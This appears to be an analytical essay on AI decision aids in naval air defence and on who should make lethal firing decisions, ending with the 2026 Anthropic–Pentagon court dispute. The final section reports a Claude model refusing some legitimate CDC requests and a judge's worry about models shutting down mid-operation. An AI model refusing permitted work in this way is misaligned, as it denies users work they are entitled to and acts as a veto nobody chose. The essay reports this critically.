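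The records used to train the model can also contain mistakes. Investigators soon knew what the *Gettysburg* had fired at, but nobody recovers every drone that falls into the sea at night. If specialists accept each crew's labels, the model will learn the crews' errors.

Models are hard to test on rare attacks. If a model recognises 300 attackers in a row, its developers can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 100 attackers of that kind. DefenseScoop quotes the acting Navy secretary as writing that naval forces defeated "hundreds" of drones and missiles from Iran and its proxies in 2026. That may be enough to test a model on familiar weapons, but it reveals little about whether the model would recognise a missile that nobody has fired yet.

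Harmless aircraft are much more common than hostile ones, so developers can measure false alarms using thousands of ordinary flights, but few of those flights would head towards a ship in a gunfight, as Flight 655 did. A separate warning that a track is unlike anything in the training data would be a useful safeguard. Such warnings are imperfect, but they would give the TAO a reason to put less weight on the score.

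### Do people and AI do better together?

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI system usually did better than people alone, but worse than the AI alone. The combination beat people alone by about 0.64 standard deviations and fell short of whichever was better, the person or the AI, by about 0.23.

For example, if an officer is right 80% of the time and a system 90%, the two together might reach 86%, because the officer accepts much of the good advice but wrongly overrules some of it. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination tended to beat both. This matters on a ship because a TAO may have information the system lacks, such as a radio call from a returning pilot.

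Some of the best evidence of benefit comes from medicine. In a Swedish trial with almost 106,000 women, radiologists using AI found 29% more breast cancers than radiologists following the usual practice, in which two people read each scan. False alarms barely rose, from 1.4% to 1.5%, and the radiologists using AI did 44% fewer readings. The AI marked suspicious areas and identified the scans that needed a second reader. Cancer appeared in only about 6 of every 1,000 women, so the trial shows AI can help people find rare targets. The trial didn't test the AI alone, and radiologists have more time to decide than a TAO.

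Military tests have also found gains. In a 2025 US Air Force experiment on managing air battles, evaluators judged 97% of the best software's plans workable, compared with 48% of those from human teams, which took about 19 minutes. After an earlier round that year, Major General Robert Claude said that some of the machine's fast plans were not fully viable. The Air Force was evaluating its own programme, and the quality of a plan doesn't show whether an officer would notice a bad one.

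Other experiments found that recommendations made decisions worse. Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) asked people in a simulated drone mission to tell enemies from civilians and decide whether to fire. A robot then gave its opinion, which was random. When it disagreed, people changed their minds in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. Because the advice was random, the experiment shows how much bad advice influences people, not how much harm a typical system would do.

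The form of the advice matters too. In a 2007 experiment by Ericka Rovira and colleagues, 18 people matched weapons to targets in a simulated command post. Reliable automation made them faster. When the automation failed, their accuracy fell more if it had recommended a choice than if it had only organised the information. This supports the TADMUS designers' preference for displays that show what is known.

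A recommendation can also influence a decision by leaving out options. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that systems that select the options narrow people's choices before human review begins. If a screen offers a TAO three weapons, for instance, the TAO may compare the weapons and forget to ask whether to fire at all. The list should therefore include "wait" and "call the carrier".

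*Synthesized Command & Control*, by the same two writers in Breaking Defense, proposes building a commander's intentions into the software beforehand, because approval at the last step comes too late. Captains already do something similar with doctrine statements. Both approaches are limited because nobody can foresee every case. The proposal includes a mathematical model but no experiment.

There is no clear public evidence from a test comparing a full CIC team, an AI system and the two together on a realistic mix of attackers and airliners. Until a navy runs such a test, results from other fields are only a rough guide.

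### Explanations, confidence displays and delays

Explanations of AI recommendations don't reliably help people reject bad advice. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people AI help with judging reviews and answering law-school admission questions. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found no clear overall benefit from explanations or confidence figures. Officials nevertheless often treat explanation as the main safeguard. In GovCIO Media's *Inside the Navy's Push for Trustworthy AI at the Tactical Edge*, Rear Admiral Susan BryerJoyner argues that staff must understand how AI systems develop their recommendations.

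A list of reasons can sound convincing without giving the TAO anything to check. "Low, fast and no IFF reply" is a plausible explanation for calling the friendly jet a missile. "25% without IFF; last correct IFF reply from any friendly aircraft 40 minutes ago" would be more useful, because it points to a possible fault that the crew can check for.

Confidence displays have worked better in some tasks. In 2006 John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested pilots in a simulator with an aid that diagnosed ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw continuous updates of the aid's confidence stalled less often and were more likely to reverse a wrong decision. Lu Wang and colleagues (2009) tested 24 people on a simulated combat task with an aid that, like IFF, could confirm friends but otherwise returned "unknown". People who knew how reliable the aid was adjusted their willingness to shoot more appropriately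 than those who didn't.

Knowing when to trust a system doesn't always lead to better decisions. In a 2020 experiment by Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues, people relied on an AI more when its confidence score was high and less when it was low, but their decisions were no more accurate overall. They had little information that the AI lacked, so they had no better basis for a decision when they doubted it. A low score is more useful to a TAO who can get more information by calling the carrier or sending a fighter to look.

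Delays and similar obstacles can reduce blind acceptance of AI advice. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) made some people wait for the advice, decide before seeing it, or ask to see it. These people accepted fewer wrong recommendations than people who saw the advice and an explanation immediately. They also tended to dislike the designs that worked best, so a navy that chose its displays based on officers' preferences might choose less effective ones.

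A ship could use the same idea when it has time. For an unidentified aircraft ten minutes away, the TAO could say what it probably is before seeing the system's answer, then check the aircraft's height, IFF and schedule if the two answers disagree. This might take ten of the 25 seconds available for a sea-skimming missile, so in that case the system should show its answer at once. Too many prompts would also cause trouble. A 2020 Navy SBIR request, *Machine Clustered and Labeled Decision Tracks Derived from AI-enabled Intent Recognition*, required a decision aid to limit how often it made recommendations, which is sensible given the silenced alarm on the *Stark*.

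## Should the final decision to kill stay with a trained human?

Making the TAO form a view before seeing the system's answer is worthwhile only if the TAO makes the final decision. People who think a human should always make that decision often overstate their case. A rule requiring a person to approve every shot would also cover interceptors fired at missiles, and the earlier time budget left at most about 25 seconds for that decision.

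A more defensible claim is that before a ship fires at something that may have people in it, a trained officer should judge that particular target and have the time, information and authority to refuse. Machines may do everything that leads up to the decision, and may also shoot down missiles by themselves, because a missile has nobody aboard.

People give five reasons for leaving the final decision to kill with a trained human: officers understand context and intent, someone must answer for a death, the law of war requires judgment, a machine can't respect the person it kills, and skilled people can keep a ship fighting when its computers fail. If the only reason is that people judge better, the case for human control ends once machines judge better, but better machines wouldn't affect an argument based on respect for the victim.

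### Context and intent

Deciding whether an aircraft is hostile means working out what its pilot wants, and people practise judging what others want all their lives. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, argues in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that fully autonomous weapons without proper oversight can't be relied on to show the "critical judgment" of trained troops. Ringquist and Thompson, who teach at a US Army staff school, write in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (2026) that an experienced person can fill gaps in the data when there are only seconds to decide.

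A good example is the coordinator who asked why an attacker would fly so slowly towards an Aegis cruiser, and held fire on what turned out to be a friendly aircraft.

But people also get this wrong. A person made the decision on the *Stark*, the *Vincennes* and the *Gettysburg*, and each crew had data that should have changed it. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, who has argued since the 2000s that machines could behave more ethically in battle than soldiers do, cites the *Vincennes* as a case of "scenario fulfillment" that a machine might avoid. Arkin also points out that a robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can wait for better evidence. That advantage disappears on a destroyer, where waiting endangers some 300 people whether a machine or the captain decides when to fire.

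The argument from context is therefore strong only while the TAO has information that the system lacks. It would be much weaker against a system that could monitor the voice circuits, read the flight schedule and take account of the morning's gunfight. Language models can already do parts of this, so a navy that relies on this argument alone should expect to revisit it.

### Someone to answer for a death

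The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that if an autonomous weapon killed people unlawfully, nobody could fairly be blamed. The programmer didn't choose the target, the commander couldn't predict the choice, and punishing a machine makes no sense. He concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

Pyle (2019), a Navy lawyer, disagrees in *The Culture of Command*. Pyle starts from the destroyer *Fitzgerald*'s 2017 collision with a merchant ship near Japan, which killed seven sailors. The captain had gone to bed, and the officer of the deck failed to manoeuvre and didn't make the call to the captain that Navy procedures required. The Navy still relieved the captain and brought charges, which it later dropped for reasons unrelated to their substance.

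Pyle then imagines the same collision with an automated system steering. A human subordinate may be tired, distracted or disobedient, whereas a machine follows its programming. Pyle argues that if captains are responsible for subordinates, who are less predictable, they should also be responsible for the machine. The prospect of blame would discourage them from using systems whose behaviour they couldn't predict.

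Alex Leveringhaus, whom Pyle quotes, objects that command responsibility governs relationships between people, and that a machine can't take part in a relationship of authority and obedience. This is a good objection to extending the international legal doctrine to machines, since that doctrine makes commanders liable for certain crimes by their subordinates. It has less force against the US Navy's tradition, which holds captains responsible for almost everything that happens on their ships.

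If Pyle is right, holding someone accountable for a death doesn't require a human to decide on each target. A captain who writes a doctrine statement, loads it and turns the key can answer for what the system shoots.

But the argument depends on the machine being predictable. It works better for a doctrine statement, which the captain can read, than for a learned model, especially if engineers ashore change the model's weights during a deployment. Pyle acknowledges the criticism that captains train their sailors but may have almost no control over how a machine learned to behave. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled. It would be fairer to hold the captain responsible for the mode in which the system is used, where and for how long, and to hold the Navy and the manufacturer responsible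 for what the model does within its tested limits. Someone would have to write down those limits in terms a captain could use.

### What the law of war requires

Human Rights Watch and the philosopher Peter Asaro both argued in 2012 that the law of war requires human judgment. An attacker must distinguish military targets from civilians, take feasible precautions, and refrain if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The San Remo Manual, a 1994 restatement of the law of naval warfare by international experts, applies similar duties at sea. Asaro compares killing in war with a criminal trial, in which a person has to interpret the rules rather than simply apply them.

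The best reply comes from the US Defense Department's law of war manual, which places these duties on people, not on weapons, so a commander can meet them before the weapon selects a target. Directive 3000.09 treats human judgment similarly. This argument is convincing for a missile over open water, because there are seldom civilians to weigh against the ship and the captain can settle the question in advance.

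Which precautions are feasible depends on the time available. If a crew has several minutes to identify an aircraft that took off from a civil airport, it can check the aircraft's height, its code and the airline schedule. A captain who let a system fire without those checks would be hard to defend, but the system might do the checks itself, and faster. The law supports human control more strongly when someone has to compare unlike things, such as the danger to a tanker and the danger to an airliner flying close behind a suspected attacker.

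### Respect for the person killed

Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that machines without morality or mortality should not have the power of life and death over people. On this view, only someone who understands what a life is and could decide to spare it should decide to take it. A machine that sorts people into targets and non-targets treats them as objects even when it sorts them correctly.

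It is unclear how much respect a naval officer's decision conveys, though. The TAO sees a symbol and a track number, and the people in the aircraft never learn who or what decided. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher has questioned whether autonomous weapons threaten dignity more than other weapons that kill from a distance. A passenger might also prefer whichever arrangement was less likely to shoot down the aircraft. If human control led to two mistaken shootdowns and machine control to one, choosing human control to show respect would mean that one more planeload of people died.

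Heyns's argument still has some weight. Many people would object to a computer that passed death sentences, even if it convicted fewer innocent people than juries did. But defending a ship differs from carrying out an execution, because the crew is trying to stop an attack. Respect for the victim is a reason to prefer a human decision when people and machines are about equally accurate, but a weak one if human decisions would lead to many more deaths.

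### When the computers fail

*Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems* argues on more practical grounds that the American armed forces have put speed ahead of resilience for decades. Each networked device gives an enemy another way in. A corrupted program can do wider harm than a soldier who changes sides, because it can affect every unit that uses it.

In an invented example, 100 ships each meet one ambiguous aircraft. If each officer decides independently and has a 1% chance of firing wrongly, the fleet averages one wrongful shot, and the chance of more than five is below 1 in 1,000. If all the ships instead use the same software, with a 1% chance of a shared fault that makes it fire wrongly, the average is still one wrongful shot, but there is a 1% chance that all 100 ships fire wrongly. In reality, officers' mistakes aren't fully independent, because officers share training,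 orders and intelligence reports.

The article recommends that the armed forces keep some older stand-alone equipment, train people to navigate and fight without networks, and leave more decisions to people. Skilled operators can also notice when equipment starts to behave oddly. In 2015, the US Naval Academy brought back lessons in navigating by the stars, partly in case an enemy attacked GPS.

As the *Gettysburg* showed, though, people add little protection against a faulty picture unless they use an independent source, such as a lookout, a voice circuit or a separate radar. The article also concedes that highly automated systems are worth the risk where speed is critical. It makes a good case for having skilled people aboard, but doesn't show that they must approve every shot while the computers are working.

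### Salvos and full machine authority

Human approval is even harder when several missiles arrive at once. Suppose ten sea-skimming missiles appear together, and the TAO needs six seconds to look at each track and approve a shot. In 25 seconds the TAO can assess four, and the other six will reach the ship's last defences before anyone has considered them.

The TAO could approve firing on all ten tracks with one command. That would be fast enough, but nobody would have looked at each track, and the ship would also fire on any friendly jet among the ten. Approving a group is sensible only if all its tracks behave alike, with none slower or higher than the rest.

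Some large attacks leave more time. On 9 January 2024, by US Central Command's count, the Houthis launched 18 drones, two anti-ship cruise missiles and one ballistic missile at ships in the Red Sea. Most were drones, which usually fly slowly enough to give people several minutes to respond, and several ships and carrier jets shared the defense. An enemy that could afford 21 fast missiles would leave the defenders less time.

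Some writers would give machines full authority where time is shortest. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed that the United States build an AI system to detect a nuclear attack and direct a response that leaders had chosen beforehand. They feared that faster missiles would leave a president too little time to decide. Arkin makes a more limited proposal, in which machines would fight alongside soldiers in narrow roles, and only if they obeyed the law of war better than people do.

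Lowther and McGiffin's reasoning about time also applies to a ship's guns, but an interceptor fired at a false radar contact wastes up to a few million dollars, while a nuclear response to one could kill millions of people. Giving a machine full authority to fire is easiest to justify when a mistaken shot would probably hit nothing, as with a small, very fast object just above the waves. Lack of time alone doesn't justify it, because a crew can also run out of time when the contact is an airliner.

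### Control in name only

A navy can keep a person in the loop and still have a machine make the decision. Someone who has two seconds to press a button labelled "approve", and sees only the system's recommendation, will nearly always press it. The British campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 to rule out such arrangements. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven later proposed two conditions for this control. The system must respond to the reasons that matter to the people in charge, and its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands the system and accepts responsibility for what it does.

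Reports from Gaza show how approval can become a formality. In April 2024 +972 Magazine quoted Israeli intelligence officers who said they had spent about 20 seconds on each person marked as a militant by a system called Lavender, mostly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts examined targets independently. Ringquist and Thompson also use the war as an example of AI cutting the time for targeting decisions from hours or minutes to seconds. These targets were people on land, many of them at home, so the lack of time was largely a choice, unlike the time limit an incoming missile imposes.

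A navy could measure whether its officers have real control. In a hypothetical exercise, the system makes 200 recommendations to fire, including 20 that the instructors have deliberately made wrong.

| | Wrong recommendations refused | Right recommendations refused |
|---|---|---|
| Officer with two seconds | 1 of 20 (5%) | 9 of 180 (5%) |
| Officer with a minute and a second source | 14 of 20 (70%) | 9 of 180 (5%) |

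The hurried officer refuses good and bad advice equally often, so a random delay would do as much good. The other officer adds something the machine lacks. The refusal rate alone would be misleading, because an officer who refused half of all advice would look independent while making the ship less safe.

Officers also need to be able to refuse a machine's recommendation without harming their careers. The exercise can't detect pressure to accept recommendations unless the navy treats refusals the same way in the exercise as it does at sea.

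Nominal human control may be worse than none, because the navy will believe it has a safeguard and may therefore accept a less accurate system. The operator also takes the blame for a decision that nobody could have made properly in the time available. If there is no time for human judgment, it would be more honest to call the engagement automatic, test the system to that standard and hold the captain responsible for enabling it.

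### Losing the habit of judgment

Even an officer with enough time to exercise judgment may gradually stop doing so. Ringquist and Thompson base this warning on Aristotle, who held that people acquire practical wisdom by practising it, much as they become brave by acting bravely. A commander who repeatedly accepts a system's answer is also forming a habit. Ringquist and Thompson call the result "moral deskilling" and argue that it can happen even when the system makes decisions more accurate. They also think commanders who routinely ignore useful tools lack prudence, so they advise using AI in ways that exercise the commander's judgment.

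Their argument is philosophical, and they don't measure any loss. Evidence from other professions suggests the worry is reasonable. In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland did without AI. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of these patients before their clinics introduced an AI aid, and in 22% afterwards. The study compared two periods rather than randomly assigned groups, so something else may explain part of the fall.

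In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots who normally flew with a lot of automation. Their skill at handling the aircraft had mostly survived, but many had trouble keeping track of their position and recognising instrument failures. These two tasks are closer to a TAO's work than handling the aircraft is.

If a system is right about 98% of ambiguous contacts and a TAO meets 50 of them in a deployment, one recommendation will be wrong on average. The TAO has to notice that one, after perhaps agreeing correctly with the other 49 and having little reason to think hard about any of them. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983, arguing that automation leaves people with the hardest cases and takes away the practice that would prepare them.

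Even if machines do the work better, officers' lost skills matter when the navy still counts on the TAO as the safeguard, or when the system may stop working in a battle. A ship could hide the recommendations during some quiet watches and all routine challenges, then compare the officers' answers with the system's. This would slightly reduce accuracy on easy contacts, but it would show the captain which officers could still manage without the system.

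### Four ways to share the decision

A navy has several options between requiring a person to approve every shot and giving the system full authority. It could require human approval for crewed or ambiguous targets and let the system fire at missiles without approval. It could let the system fire automatically while a person on the loop holds a veto. It could leave firing to people but let the system block shots that look mistaken. Or it could shift authority to the system as time runs out.

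The table applies each arrangement to a sea-skimming missile, an unidentified aircraft climbing from a civil airport, and the friendly jet that returns low and fast with a broken transponder.

| Arrangement | Sea-skimming missile | Climbing aircraft | Friendly jet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval except against missiles | The system fires in time | The TAO has minutes to check | Safe unless the system labels the jet a missile |
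| Human veto | The system fires in time | Safe unless the aircraft meets the conditions and the TAO fails to object | The TAO has about ten seconds to object |
| Machine veto | The TAO still has to fire within 25 seconds | The system may block a mistaken shot because of the climb | The system may block the shot if the jet's height looks wrong for a missile |
| Authority depends on time | The system fires in time | The TAO decides | The system may fire, because a suspected missile leaves little time |

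Requiring human approval to fire on anything except missiles is appealing because it matches the claim that people should decide about killing people. Its weakness is that someone or something must first decide whether a track is a missile. In 2003, a Patriot battery applied a rule for missiles to a British Tornado aircraft and shot it down.

A human veto works the same way in all three cases, so it is simple but badly suited to the climbing aircraft. When there are minutes to spare, the ship should hold fire if a busy TAO says nothing.

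A machine veto is the least familiar arrangement. Arkin has proposed an "ethical governor" that would stop a robot from taking unlawful shots. Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott have argued for weapons with just enough AI to block attacks on targets such as those marked with a Red Cross symbol, even if a person orders them. On the *Vincennes*, a system that compared the order to fire with the aircraft's recorded height and civil transponder code might have stopped the launch.

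The value of a machine veto depends on how often the crew's shots would be mistaken. Suppose the veto blocks 80% of mistaken shots and 2% of correct ones. If blocking a correct shot is as bad as firing a mistaken one, the veto is worthwhile when more than about 2.4% of the crew's shots would be mistaken. If it is ten times as bad, that figure rises to 20%. A veto that the captain can override would do less harm. The system could interrupt the launch, show "climbing, civil code", and fire if the captain turned the key again. An enemy could still try to trigger the veto by sending a civil code, so the crew would need to practise overriding it.

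Letting authority depend on time comes closest to how ships already work. In 2009 Henryk Arciszewski and colleagues in the Netherlands described a naval system that divides work between operator and machine track by track. The machine takes on more as the operator's workload rises, within limits the crew has agreed beforehand. But the time available depends on what the track is, which the system can only estimate. A missile at the friendly jet's distance would leave seconds to decide, while the jet itself poses no threat and sets no deadline. If a radar fault or a landing helicopter made the crew detect the jet late, the decision would pass to the machine just when the tactical picture was worst.

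Navies can combine these arrangements. A system could fire by itself only if time is short and the track fits a narrow description of a missile. A description that requires flying below 30 metres would include the missile at 4 metres and exclude the jet at 120. Anything else would need a person's approval, and a machine veto could give the crew one more chance to notice a climb. However, a person would also have to approve firing at a missile flying at 100 metres, and the delay might lose the ship its second attempt to stop it. A captain could accept that risk in a tense peace and widen the description in a war, when fewer friendly or neutral aircraft are likely to match it.

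### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US government and the AI company Anthropic went to court after disagreeing about who may limit the use of AI in weapons. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The terms for the Pentagon barred its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two bans.

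Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because of reliability. Amodei called partly autonomous weapons vital and said that fully autonomous ones might be critical to national defence, but that current AI systems were not reliable enough to run them. He offered to work with the Pentagon on improving the systems, but said the Pentagon had not accepted. This objection is much narrower than Heyns's because it could change once the systems improve.

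The Pentagon thought that the government, not a supplier, should make decisions about lawful military operations. At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with the company, later said that Anthropic had expected officials to call it in real time for any exception. No ship could do that during an attack. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond its usage terms, and noted that it had no technical means of enforcing even those.

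On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might enable sabotage or spying, and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March. That day Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

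Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, and the courts reached opposite results. In California, Lin blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, had given the company no fair chance to respond, and had applied a law about sabotage by adversaries too broadly. The Pentagon could still choose another AI supplier under the ruling.

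On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought it reasonable to treat the company as a risk because of its restrictions, and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation.

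Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not change or switch off a deployed model. But a model can still refuse a request because of how its developer trained it. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners worked out a fix. In a combat system, such a refusal would be a veto that no captain had chosen or practised overriding. Testing before deployment should find many such refusals, though probably not all.

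Neither court decided whether a person must approve each shot. The phrase "all lawful uses" leaves that question to Congress and to Pentagon policy, which already permits some autonomous weapons. One supplier's terms can also settle little, because the Pentagon can buy a different model. But a developer may know better than its customer where its model fails, so a navy should want to hear the developer's warnings even if it rejects the company's right to impose a limit.

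Both cases were still open in the autumn. The government's appeal against Lin's March order was continuing in October, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. In the other case, Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington for a rehearing on 13 October (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.
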